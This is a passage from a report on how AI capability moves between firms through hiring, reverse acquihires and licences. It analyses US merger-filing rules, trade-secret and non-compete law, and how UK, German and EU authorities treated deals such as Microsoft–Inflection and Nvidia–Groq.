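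Meta announced no payment to these laboratories and no licence to their technology. Press accounts often combine this recruitment with Meta's deal with Scale AI earlier the same month. Although Scale's former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went on to lead the new division, a record of transfers needs separate entries for the two, because Meta bought a stake in Scale AI but gained only staff and their knowledge from OpenAI.

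Thinking Machines Lab has both gained and lost staff through this kind of hiring. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 with several colleagues from OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg proposed buying the company and, when Murati declined, tried to recruit more than a dozen of its staff. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta that October. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz. OpenAI got back people it had trained, along with whatever they had learned while away.

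A transfer made by hiring alone has no deal document, so the evidence comes from employees' public profiles, the new employer's announcements and the author lists of technical papers. A set of departures deserves its own entry when the people worked on the same project, left within weeks of each other and joined the same firm.

When several people move from one laboratory to another, their former jobs matter more than their number. Five people who ran pretraining, data preparation, fine-tuning, evaluation and the computing cluster could probably reconstruct most of a training pipeline, while five specialists in speech recognition could not. A headline would give the same number in both cases.

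### Laboratories founded by leavers

When employees leave to start their own company, no established firm announces their arrival, and the first public evidence may be a funding round. Discovery Loop is a large recent example. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), dates its launch to 5 August 2026 and names four founders, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. All four came from Google, where Dean had worked since 1999 and was chief scientist, and Vinyals had been one of the leaders of Gemini.

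The company wants AI agents to propose experiments, run them, study the results and try again. 刘 (2026), in *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, reports that the company will begin by improving its own machine-learning algorithms, with people still helping to supply new ideas. In December it closed a first funding round of $1.2 billion and had a team of 43, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

刘 cites an account that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, met the four several times to persuade them to stay at Google. Alphabet then invested in the new company, and Google agreed to supply it with cloud computing, so this was not quite a transfer by hiring alone. None of the announcements mentions a licence to Google's software.

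Discovery Loop's own account suggests that it managed without a licence. The company told Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, that it had built its own tools within days of launching. They included a version-control system, which keeps track of changes to code, and a cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to computers. Dean and Ghemawat had designed some of Google's best-known systems for spreading work across many machines, so they already knew what such tools had to do. AI coding agents may also have sped up the work. Leaving their old employer's code behind seems to have delayed the founders only slightly in building basic tools. The company has not shown that the same holds for a full training pipeline.

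Dean gave a related reason for leaving when he spoke at Stanford University. He said that only giants such as Google once had the computing infrastructure for large-scale machine-learning research, but a small team with enough money can now rent it. Poolside's failure illustrated how access to chips can limit transfers. Renting weakens that limit, because famous founders who cannot take their employer's chips with them can raise the money to rent others. Suppliers still need spare capacity, however, and $1.2 billion is less than Poolside said it needed for the cluster it lost.

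Alphabet's stake is weak evidence of how close the two companies are. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counts more than 6,000 companies that Google has acquired, supported or invested in, so a Google investment alone is too common to indicate a transfer. The combination of former staff, money and cloud computing is stronger evidence. Alphabet is also less likely to sue over secrets, because it partly owns the company.

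Other researchers have also left large firms for start-ups. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs, which according to Stanciuc raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was four months old. Tim Rocktäschel left Google to co-found Recursive Superintelligence, and Peter Norvig, once Google's head of research, later joined it. SynBioBeta quotes Rocktäschel explaining that a start-up has "much less bureaucracy and politics". If that is the main attraction, a large firm cannot stop such departures with higher pay alone.

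### What departing staff may take with them

Dean joked at Stanford that he had been unemployed for only one second. 刘 puts the Stanford event about twelve and a half hours after Dean left Google. California law makes such quick moves possible. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that stops a person from working in a lawful profession or business. This includes non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. Since 2024, California has also treated these clauses as unenforceable when they were signed outside the state, although courts in other states may disagree.

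The main exception is the sale of a business. An owner who sells all of their shares in a company can validly promise the buyer not to compete with it. A founder who sells a start-up outright can therefore be bound by such a promise, but one who only takes a job at a larger firm is normally free to leave and compete with it. The larger firm can still use pay to discourage this, for example by granting shares that the founder receives only after several years.

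California employees owe their employer loyalty while they work there. They may plan a new company in their own time, but they risk a lawsuit if they use the employer's resources for it or organise a mass departure of colleagues before resigning.

British employers have more control over when departing employees can join a rival. They can put an employee on "garden leave", paying normal salary through the notice period while keeping the person away from work. The person is still an employee and so cannot start at a rival. Courts in England will also enforce a non-compete clause after the notice period if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest such as confidential information. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such terms to keep some British staff out of rival firms for up to a year, with pay.

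After a year's wait, someone who led a training run will still remember how to organise one, but their knowledge of the old employer's latest results will be out of date. For people hired from British laboratories, a tracker should record both the announcement date and the date they start work, which may be many months apart.

Trade-secret law applies in both places and restricts what people may use rather than where they may work. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Source code, unpublished training settings and lists of failed experiments can all qualify. The owner can sue someone who takes such information improperly, or a firm that uses it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was taken improperly.

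Employees keep their general skill and experience. A researcher may use everything they have learned about diagnosing an unstable training run, but may not copy the file of settings that fixed one or use those settings from memory. The boundary between general skill and confidential information is hard to draw because much of an expert's judgement comes from confidential experiments. Under the federal Act, a judge cannot forbid someone to take a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

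xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much an employer has to prove when a rival hires its staff. In September 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued in federal court in California, accusing OpenAI of hiring its staff to obtain secrets, including source code and knowledge of how xAI ran its data centres. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it described what departing employees had allegedly done without adequately alleging that OpenAI had told them to take secrets or had used any. The judge allowed xAI to file an amended complaint, so the court docket may show later filings.

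Complaints of this kind can be useful even when they fail, because they may name the people who moved, the dates and the files involved. Those details belong in the record as reported, not confirmed, because they come from one side of a dispute. A tracker can infer much less from the absence of a lawsuit, since the old employer may have lost nothing it could legally protect, or may have lost a great deal and been unable to prove it.

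## Finding out whether a deal had to be reported in the United States

Firms that file a merger notice give the US government a copy of the deal agreement, which would settle most of the "unclear" entries above. Microsoft and Inflection never filed a notice, according to Fridman, although $650 million was several times the reporting threshold for acquisitions. Whether firms broke the law by not filing depends on the test in the HSR Act, whose steps are applied in order. For reverse acquihires, the first step is nearly always the difficult one.

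### The test in order

**Did anyone acquire voting securities or assets?** Voting securities are shares that let the holder vote for a company's directors. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* also lists controlling interests in businesses that are not corporations, such as partnerships. A job offer is not a voting security, a controlling interest or an asset, and firms have assumed that a non-exclusive licence isn't either.

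**Is the deal large enough?** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department, revises the dollar thresholds every January. The official notice for 2026 is the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), and Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* explains the figures. They apply to deals that close on or after 17 February 2026:

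- Up to $133.9 million, the firms don't have to file.
- Above $535.5 million, they must file whatever their size.
- In between, they must file only if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million.

An older deal is judged by the thresholds for its own year. Before February 2026, for example, the lowest threshold was $126.4 million. Most of the deals in this field are far above the top threshold, so the size of the parties rarely matters. Covariant, at $380 million, is an exception. Adept could fall on either side of the lowest threshold, because $25 million would be too small to report and $330 million would not. Fridman explains that for a purchase of assets, the FTC uses the price paid or the fair market value, whichever is greater.

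**Does an exemption apply?** An investor can buy up to 10% of a company's voting shares without filing if it does not intend to influence the business. Another exemption covers assets abroad that produce few sales in the United States, which may matter for foreign start-ups.

If a deal meets the test and no exemption applies, the firms must file and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more documents.

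Amazon's purchase of Decart's software easily passes the first two steps, since Amazon is buying assets for about $7.5 billion. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI did not require a filing if the shares were non-voting, as press reports described them.

The two parts of Nvidia's deal with Poolside have to be assessed separately. The $6 billion licence is non-exclusive and probably not reportable on the traditional view, but the $1 billion investment is well above the top threshold if the shares carry votes. The investment buys less than 10% of Poolside, but Nvidia would find it hard to argue that it is a passive investor when it is also licensing the company's software and hiring its engineers. Nvidia may therefore have had to file for the investment but not for the larger licence. In the later Groq funding round, which valued the company at $3.5 billion, a stake of about 4% would have been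 enough to cross the lowest threshold.

### Why exclusive licences count

A fully exclusive licence allows only the licensee to use the technology. The owner keeps little beyond the legal title, so the effect is close to a sale, and the FTC has treated such licences as acquisitions of assets. An owner who grants a non-exclusive licence gives up little more than the right to sue the licensee for using the technology.

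The law is most developed for medicines. Drug companies often grant an exclusive patent licence while keeping a limited right to make the drug for the licensee. The FTC made those deals reportable, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld its rule. Fridman concludes from the case that a transfer of rights need not be exclusive to count. That seems too broad, because the patent owners had kept only the right to make the drug for the licensee, who alone could sell it. The case better supports another of Fridman's points, that the FTC may write a filing rule for a single industry. But the court deferred to the FTC's reading of the statute under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. A court would now decide for itself what Congress meant by "assets".

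In guidelines from 2017, the agencies added that they may analyse a licence as a merger if it is non-exclusive on paper but "exclusive in fact". Inflection's licence to Microsoft might fit that description, since Inflection's change of direction may have left Microsoft as the only serious user of the technology. Groq's licence to Nvidia fits it less well because Groq plans to deploy racks built on the same technology. The guidelines cover how the agencies judge a deal's effect on competition, so they don't settle whether the firms had to file.

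Fridman doubts that a rule about licences would achieve much. If only the licence counted, Microsoft and Inflection could have labelled most of the payment as the price of the promise not to sue.

### The rule against avoiding a filing

Federal regulations also cover firms that structure a deal to avoid a filing. The agencies disregard the structure and apply the HSR test to the substance of the deal.

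When Canon bought a medical-equipment business from Toshiba, for example, Toshiba sold all the voting shares in the business to a specially created company for $900 and sold Canon a single non-voting share for $6 billion. On paper, Canon had bought no voting securities, and the special company held the business until Canon could take control. The US government sued, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $5 million to settle, less than 0.1% of the price.

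Reverse acquihires are harder to bring under this rule. Canon ended up owning a company, so the agencies found that its deal was in substance an ordinary acquisition. Microsoft hired about seventy people and took a licence, and the agencies would still have to show that this amounted to an acquisition of assets.

They would also have to show why the firms chose the structure. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, a newsletter article from early 2026, argues that most firms would have done the same deals even with no filing to avoid, because they wanted to close quickly. But the article concedes that part of the speed comes from skipping the HSR waiting period, and a firm that skips a filing to close sooner is still avoiding the filing. A better defence would rest on motives unrelated to the Act, such as leaving the start-up's debts behind or choosing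 which of its staff to hire.

### Know-how as an acquired asset

Fridman proposes treating know-how as the asset that changes hands. The argument starts from divestiture orders, in which the agencies or a court make merging firms sell part of a business to preserve competition. The assets that firms must sell under these orders have included know-how, goodwill and technical information. A 2019 order involving the food distributor US Foods defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees, contractors, and representatives". In several cases the companies had agreed that they could transfer such assets. Fridman reasons that if one firm can sell know-how, another can acquire it. On this view, the employees in a reverse acquihire carry the know-how to their new firm, and the payment to the start-up is the price of that know-how.

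An older precedent, which Fridman mentions only in a footnote, may be more useful because it directly concerns filing. In 1990, FTC staff agreed that the Act still covered a deal reworked to include only intangible assets, among them trade secrets and know-how. Fridman also cites a 1960 ruling by a federal court in New York, which called "acquire" and "assets" "generic, imprecise terms". The court added that a company's bookkeeping is some evidence of whether it acquired an asset, though not conclusive. That could matter for the Groq deal, because the goodwill in Nvidia's accounts suggests that Nvidia obtained a business.

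The argument's weak point is that a start-up granting a non-exclusive licence keeps its documents and code, unlike a company that sells know-how under a divestiture order. The rest of the start-up's know-how is held by people who were free to leave. But by promising not to sue, the start-up lets the receiving firm use methods that trade-secret law might otherwise have barred it from using. A court could reasonably call that a transfer of an asset, but Fridman found very little case law on which intangible assets count.

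Fridman wants the agencies to close the present gap by reinterpreting a word. History supports the aim more than the method. The original Clayton Act of 1914 covered purchases of shares but not of assets, and companies used that gap until Congress amended the statute in 1950.

Not every transfer of staff would count under this proposal. Fridman suggests that the agencies consider three things:

- Dollars. They should add up everything the larger firm pays the start-up, whatever the contract calls it. Because intangible assets are hard to define, they might set a higher threshold than for ordinary acquisitions.
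- Staff. They should look at the share of the workforce that moves, how important those people are, and whether those who stay can still compete.
- The start-up's work. They should ask whether the larger firm takes it over, with the technology the team needs to continue, and whether the start-up stops or changes what it was doing.

The next table applies these tests to deals from the earlier sections.

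| Transfer | Paid to the sending firm | Staff | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | $650 million | Nearly all of some 70 | Microsoft took it over; Inflection turned to business customers |
| Nvidia–Groq | $17 billion | 150–200 engineers | Nvidia builds on the chip design; Groq keeps its cloud service |
| Nvidia–Poolside | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for shares | Offers to 109 | Nvidia plans larger models with the same pipeline |
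| Google–Character.AI | $2.7 billion | About a quarter | Character.AI stopped developing its own models |
| Meta's hires from OpenAI | None announced | Seven named in Meta's memo | OpenAI carried on |

Inflection meets all three tests. Meta's hires from OpenAI fail the first, and Fridman accepts that merger review may be wrong for hiring without a payment to the old employer. Character.AI is harder to classify because only a quarter of its staff left, but the company then gave up building models. Fridman therefore opposes setting a minimum percentage of staff. Without one, however, a firm's lawyers could not be sure beforehand whether a deal was reportable, and firms that guess wrong face a fine for every day they fail to file.

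### Objections to closing the gap

The most obvious objection is that hiring people for more money is competition, which competition law is supposed to encourage. Fridman replies that the firms didn't only raise salaries but also paid the start-ups far more than a normal licence fee. For comparison, Fridman cites AI data licences at $500,000 to $50 million a year, and $240 million as the largest upfront fee for a drug licence as of 2018.

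The benchmarks are rough, since a licence to use data differs from a licence to use a training pipeline. Fridman also describes $240 million as about a third of the lowest payment in a reverse acquihire, overlooking Covariant's $380 million and the $25 million licence fee Haekens gives for Adept. The comparison is still striking for the largest deals, but it does not prove that the buyers were paying for staff. In Groq's case, the licensed technology went into a product.

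Some economists worry that a rich firm will hire scarce people mainly to keep them from rivals. Competition on the Merits is sceptical. In the economic models it discusses, the harm arises when a firm finds a talented team before a better-suited employer does, which is unlikely with AI researchers whom every large laboratory already knows. The article also objects that using people inefficiently is different from weakening competition, and that people can leave, citing evidence that acquihired workers quit at higher rates than other new employees. But Fridman cites research in which hiring whole teams reduced turnover. Both could be right if acquired teams leave more often than ordinary recruits but less often than people hired away from their team.

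Start-ups also need a way to pay back their investors. Fridman points out that reviewing a deal doesn't mean prohibiting it, and that the agencies might have approved all of these deals, but also notes that most companies abandon or restructure a deal once the agencies flag it. For a start-up with a few weeks to find money, a long investigation could be as damaging as a ban. A high threshold would exempt smaller deals from review, but it wouldn't have helped a company in Poolside's position.

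### Challenging a deal that nobody reported

A deal can be illegal even if the firms had no duty to report it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. It has no dollar threshold, and the agencies can sue before or after closing. WilmerHale and Competition on the Merits both stress this, and Competition on the Merits rejects the common view that reverse acquihires escape review. It states as certain that officials examined the Inflection, Character.AI and Groq deals, but cites no documents for this.

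On this account, the structure does let a firm close the deal early and gives it a better position in court. Before a merger closes, the agencies can win by showing that harm is likely. Afterwards, judges tend to look for harm that has already happened, and they may find that prices fell or products improved. For example, the FTC sued Meta under monopoly law years after the company bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025.

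The argument about know-how also arises under Section 7, which applies only to acquisitions of shares or assets. A firm could answer that it had only hired people and taken a non-exclusive licence. The law on monopolies and anticompetitive agreements isn't limited to such acquisitions, but it generally requires more proof.

Competition on the Merits argues that a completed reverse acquihire should be fairly easy to undo, because the firms have combined no factories or other physical assets. Fridman thinks a team is very hard to separate once a large firm has absorbed it, which seems more realistic. A judge could cancel the licence, but could not order engineers back to their old jobs or undo what their new colleagues had learned. A successful lawsuit would therefore give anyone tracking capability a reason to change the licence entry in the record, but not the know-how entry.

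### What US authorities did in 2026

Early in the year, WilmerHale reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had said the agency was beginning to examine whether AI acquihires were reportable and whether some broke the rule against avoidance. Ferguson ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but said further guidance might follow within months. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, described the worry as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor".

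On 12 February a federal court in Texas struck down the expanded filing form that the FTC had introduced a year earlier. Whiteford's *Amid the FTC’s Normal Annual HSR Act Updating, Federal Court Throws Out* (2026) quotes the judge as calling the new requirements "arbitrary and capricious". The ruling changed how much firms must tell the agencies when they file, but not which deals they must report, so it neither created nor widened the gap for reverse acquihires. In March an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, and the old form came back into use, although firms may still choose the longer one.

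In the same month, Senators Warren and Blumenthal sent Nvidia the letter about Groq described earlier. Their questions about the share of staff hired and the ownership of the chip designs resemble Fridman's tests. Nvidia does not have to answer, but a published reply would be worth adding to the record.

The agencies then asked the public for advice in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*, where they reported "an uptick" in unreported deals that in practice remove a competitor. Some combined a licence with a reverse acquihire and left the start-up "intact but not competitively viable". Others used convertible securities, which an investor can later exchange for voting shares. The investor may not have to file until the exchange, and by then the competitor may already be gone. The agencies said they were considering rule changes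 for both kinds of deal and for some sales of non-exclusive licences. They also asked whether the current rules adequately cover reverse acquihires. Lawyers for a firm accused of failing to file will probably quote that question, because it suggests that the agencies were unsure of the answer.

Comments closed on 26 May. A week earlier, the FTC had asked the appeals court to pause its appeal and said it aimed to publish any proposed rules by the end of 2026 (DLA Piper, *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now*, 2026). DLA Piper expects the old rules to last into 2027, since the FTC would have to take comments on a proposal and then write a final version. No proposal had been reported by early December. Any proposal would appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. A new filing rule would normally apply to future deals, so it would not settle whether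 firms should have reported earlier ones.

The Justice Department's inquiry into the Groq deal could test the existing rules sooner. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times story of 9 September, which cited two unnamed people as saying that the department was investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department had opened the inquiry soon after the December 2025 announcement and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) covered the inquiry the next day, but it should not count as a second confirmation unless it has its own sources.

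The Times reported that the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. The maximum fine for failing to file is a little over $50,000 a day. Over eight months, that would come to about $13 million, less than 0.1% of the $17 billion that Nvidia paid Groq. A fine of that size would do little to discourage the next deal, but a finding that Nvidia should have filed might, because other firms would know that structuring a deal this way no longer lets them avoid the waiting period.

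No outcome was public by early December. The FTC's investigation of Microsoft and Inflection, which began in 2024, had also produced no published findings by May 2026, according to Fridman. A tracker should mark both deals "under investigation, no public finding" and not treat the lack of findings as approval.

### Records that anyone can read

Even when firms do file, outsiders seldom see the filing, because the HSR Act keeps it confidential and the agencies generally cannot release it unless they go to court. But the agencies publish the names of the parties when they end a waiting period early, and companies sometimes mention an HSR filing in their own announcements.

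The forms cover sales, competing products, ownership and the firms' own analysis of the market. Even firms that file don't have to report how much computing power a start-up used for its largest training run, whether its model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, or who will look after the weights. Officials may find such facts in the deal documents, but they are looking for harm to competition, so a decision not to challenge a deal doesn't show how much capability moved.

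Securities filings are often the best public substitute. A company listed on a US stock exchange must report major agreements within four business days and publish accounts every quarter. The useful details are usually in the notes on acquisitions, intangible assets, future commitments and shares granted to staff. The $17 billion figure for Groq came from these notes. But a company only has to disclose what would matter to its investors. A payment of $650 million is small for Microsoft, so a missing entry doesn't show there was no deal.

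Private start-ups publish much less. Many file a short notice called Form D with the US securities regulator when they raise money, listing the amount and the names of directors and senior managers. A new list of directors can reveal a change of control that nobody announced. Letters to investors tend to be more detailed, as Poolside's was, but they become public only through leaks, and the companies writing them want investors to approve of the deal. Lawsuits can reveal still more. The Delaware case against Groq's directors may bring out board minutes, or a memo explaining why the parties did not report the deal. WilmerHale advises clients to consider documenting a decision not to report.

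The US Patent and Trademark Office has a searchable record of changes in patent ownership. If a start-up's patents appear there under the receiving firm's name, that firm has acquired assets, whatever the firms called the deal. A search that finds nothing proves little, because trade secrets and most licences never appear in the record.

To count the people who moved, a researcher can save a copy of the start-up's team page as soon as rumours of a deal appear, since companies often take these pages down. The researcher can then check the public profiles of everyone on it after one, three and six months, because some people update theirs late and others accept an offer but never start. This takes an afternoon for a company of seventy people, and it may give a better count than any the companies publish.

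## How other authorities examine or block transfers

The British, German and EU competition authorities all concluded that Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection was a merger. The British authority cleared it, and the other two found they couldn't review it. No US authority has publicly called the deal a merger. Governments can also block transfers on security grounds, and some of those rules apply to a licence that involves no acquisition, or even to a conversation between colleagues.

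### Why Britain treated a hired team as a business

Under UK law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that brings two "enterprises" under common control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so it doesn't have to be a company. It was hard to decide whether Microsoft had obtained such activities or only "bare assets", such as equipment and staff that any firm could find separately on the open market.

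The main precedent is a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling about a ferry business. After the French operator SeaFrance went into liquidation, Eurotunnel bought three of its ships, and a co-operative of former SeaFrance employees ran them. The court upheld the CMA's view that this was a merger, because the same business had in effect carried on.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) records Microsoft's argument that it had only recruited staff. Microsoft said that Inflection's employees had resigned one by one, that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and that some people stayed or went elsewhere. It also said that Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone, and that Microsoft took the licence only so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

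The CMA answered that this technology soon becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it, so owning the rights was worth little without the people. After the deal, Inflection needed technical support from its former staff, now at Microsoft. Microsoft had also obtained a team it couldn't have assembled from separate hires, one with shared projects and ways of working that could start on Microsoft's products at once. Microsoft made the job offers only on condition that Inflection signed the release from legal claims, which makes the moves hard to describe as ordinary resignations.

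The CMA concluded that the core team and its know-how would have been enough even without the licence. Fridman wants US law to reach a similar result by treating know-how as an asset, but the British route is easier because the statutory test is based on activities. In principle, the British test could also cover group hiring with no contract between the firms. Meta's hiring of seven people from OpenAI would probably not qualify, since OpenAI carried on its business and the seven could hardly have continued it elsewhere.

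The deal also had to pass a size test. Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the CMA used the alternative test, which requires the firms together to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK. Using visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, it put the combined share at 60–70%, of which Inflection's chatbot, Pi, contributed at most five points. Most of the rest presumably came from ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because it believed Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains that such "material influence" is the lowest level of control the law recognises. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft might well have fallen below 25%.

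### What the clearance was based on

The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Pi had few users and had not sustained its user growth. Rivals did not see Pi's main selling point, its emotional intelligence, as a serious threat, and believed they could copy its features if customers came to want them. Inflection had barely started selling models to companies, and none of the potential customers who spoke to the CMA preferred its model to those of more established suppliers.

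In the decision clearing Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the CMA found that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, so the clearance isn't evidence that little was transferred.

The published text is heavily redacted, but it still improves the record of the deal given earlier:

- The licence covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to developing models and chatbots, as it stood on the date of the agreement. That very probably includes the training pipeline, but the licence apparently gave no automatic right to later versions.
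- Microsoft obtained access to computing clusters, an entry that was previously "unclear".
- Microsoft told the CMA that none of the agreements transferred Pi's users or their data.
- Inflection's shareholders gave up their claims over the hiring too, so the release went further than a promise by the company alone.
- Fridman was right that Microsoft had earlier invested in Inflection.

According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the formal inquiry did not begin until 16 July, almost four months after Microsoft announced the hires, and ended on 4 September. The CMA had been requesting documents since the spring, and it extended its deadline partly because the firms had failed to comply with some of those requests.

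Parliament changed the size tests in January 2025. The 25% test now also requires one side to have UK turnover above £10 million. A new test covers a firm with at least a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, if the other side has some connection with the UK. This test doesn't require the two firms to be competitors, so it could apply to a dominant chip maker that takes over the team of a British model developer. Ministers said in 2025 that they wanted to make the share-of-supply and material-influence tests more predictable, so the thresholds are worth checking for any new deal.

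### Why Germany and the EU did not decide the case

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, studied Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, and considered the deal a de facto takeover of Inflection (*Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024). But it could act only if the deal passed one of two tests.

Germany's usual test for merger control is based on turnover in the country, and Inflection's was too low to meet it. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) infers that officials counted the turnover of the whole start-up, since they believed the staff and agreements made up its entire competitive potential. The other test requires a deal to be worth more than €400 million and the target to have substantial operations in Germany. Microsoft had paid enough to meet the first condition,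 but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few users in Germany to meet the second.

That test works poorly for AI start-ups, because a young laboratory can have valuable methods and hardly any customers. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, has suggested lowering the threshold to €300 million and counting a company's potential or future operations in Germany. The lower threshold would not have changed the outcome for Inflection, whose price was already high enough, but counting future operations might have. *Aqui-hire*, a commentary by the law firm Noerr, cautions that companies would find such a test harder to predict.

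The European Commission did not judge how Microsoft's deal with Inflection affected competition. In its closing statement, the European Commission (2024) said that Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for models and chatbots. The deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, so the Commission invited member states to refer it, and seven did. On 3 September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. All seven states then withdrew their requests.

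In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, the Dutch authority ACM says it was concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer. It asks for a "call-in power", which would let it examine a small deal that looks harmful without requiring companies to report every small deal.

Several EU countries, including Italy, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden, already have such a power. In 2024 Italy used its power to call in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides work among AI chips, and referred the case to the Commission. The Commission approved the purchase that December, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. A reverse acqui-hire could reach the Commission the same way if a country with a call-in power has grounds to use it.

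The Commission has since rewritten its merger guidelines. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the new version applies to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. It includes the Commission's first guidance on takeovers meant to shut down a product that a rival is developing, and an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals involving start-ups and research. The April draft also extended scrutiny to labour markets and AI, according to Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU*.

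These guidelines cover how the Commission judges a merger once it has the case. They don't change the turnover thresholds or create national call-in powers, so a deal like Inflection's could still fall outside EU review. The guidance on shutting down products may not fit reverse acqui-hires well, because the receiving firm often wants the team to continue its work.

### What Apple had to disclose about Huxe

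The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is more useful for finding transfers than the EU's merger rules. Article 14 of the DMA requires very large platform companies, which the Act calls gatekeepers, to tell the Commission about planned mergers in the digital sector, however small. The Commission publishes a summary of each notice.

Apple's deal with Huxe became public through this register. Three developers who had worked on Google's NotebookLM founded Huxe, whose app turned a user's email and calendar into spoken briefings. *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that Apple obtained a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's intellectual property and the right to offer jobs to certain employees. The notice does not identify those employees or state whether any have moved, and *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe* (Bergmann, 2026)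 points out that it gives no price.

The date of the agreement is uncertain. Bergmann writes that the companies made it on 9 June 2026, but Rechsteiner gives that as the day Apple informed the Commission. Until Apple confirms when it signed, 9 June is better recorded as the notification date.

It's less clear that the Act obliged Apple to report the deal. The duty covers "concentrations", the EU's legal term for mergers, and the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says that whether an acqui-hire counts as a concentration depends on the case. Apple may have reported Huxe as a precaution, since the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for failing to notify.

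Other gatekeepers report such deals. The Commission received 36 notices in 2025, up from 16 in 2024 and three in 2023. Many of the 2025 deals concerned AI, and several were agreements to acquire talent. Mendes (2026), in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, counts the Huxe deal as at least the fourth AI-related deal Apple had disclosed in 2026.

The register covers only gatekeepers, which at the end of 2025 were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia was not on that list, so it had no duty to file its deals with Groq and Poolside there. Amazon's deal with Decart is a better one to look for in the register.

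The register is also slow. Rechsteiner and Mendes both reported the Huxe notice on 9 October, four months after Apple gave it. Huxe had announced in May that it was closing its app, and shut it down on the 28th. A start-up that abruptly closes a working product is worth checking before any official notice appears.

### Blocking a licence on security grounds

The UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, lets ministers examine purchases of assets as well as companies. Its definition of assets includes ideas, information and techniques with economic value, such as trade secrets, source code and algorithms. A firm gains control of an asset if a deal lets it use the asset, or use it more than before. A non-exclusive licence can therefore give a firm control under the Act, whereas it is uncertain whether such a licence transfers an asset under US merger law.

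The first deal the government blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence rather than the sale of a company. The University of Manchester had planned to let Beijing Infinite Vision Technology use its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensor technology, which processes images on the chip itself. The government said in its order that the technology could help build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten the UK's security. The order stopped the licence but could not withdraw what the university's researchers had already published about the sensors.

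The UK's National Security and Investment Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, and to assets abroad that are used in connection with activities in the UK. Buyers of companies in 17 sensitive fields, including parts of AI, must get approval beforehand. Licences don't need prior approval, but the government can call one in for review up to five years after the deal, provided it acts within six months of learning about it.

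Hiring someone is not in itself a reason for review under the Act. A release that allows new employees to use their old employer's secret methods might be, though ministers and the courts would have to decide. The main US screening body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, would be less useful for the deals in this field because it reviews foreign investment, and a deal between two American firms, such as Nvidia and Groq, is normally outside its remit.

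### When a conversation counts as an export

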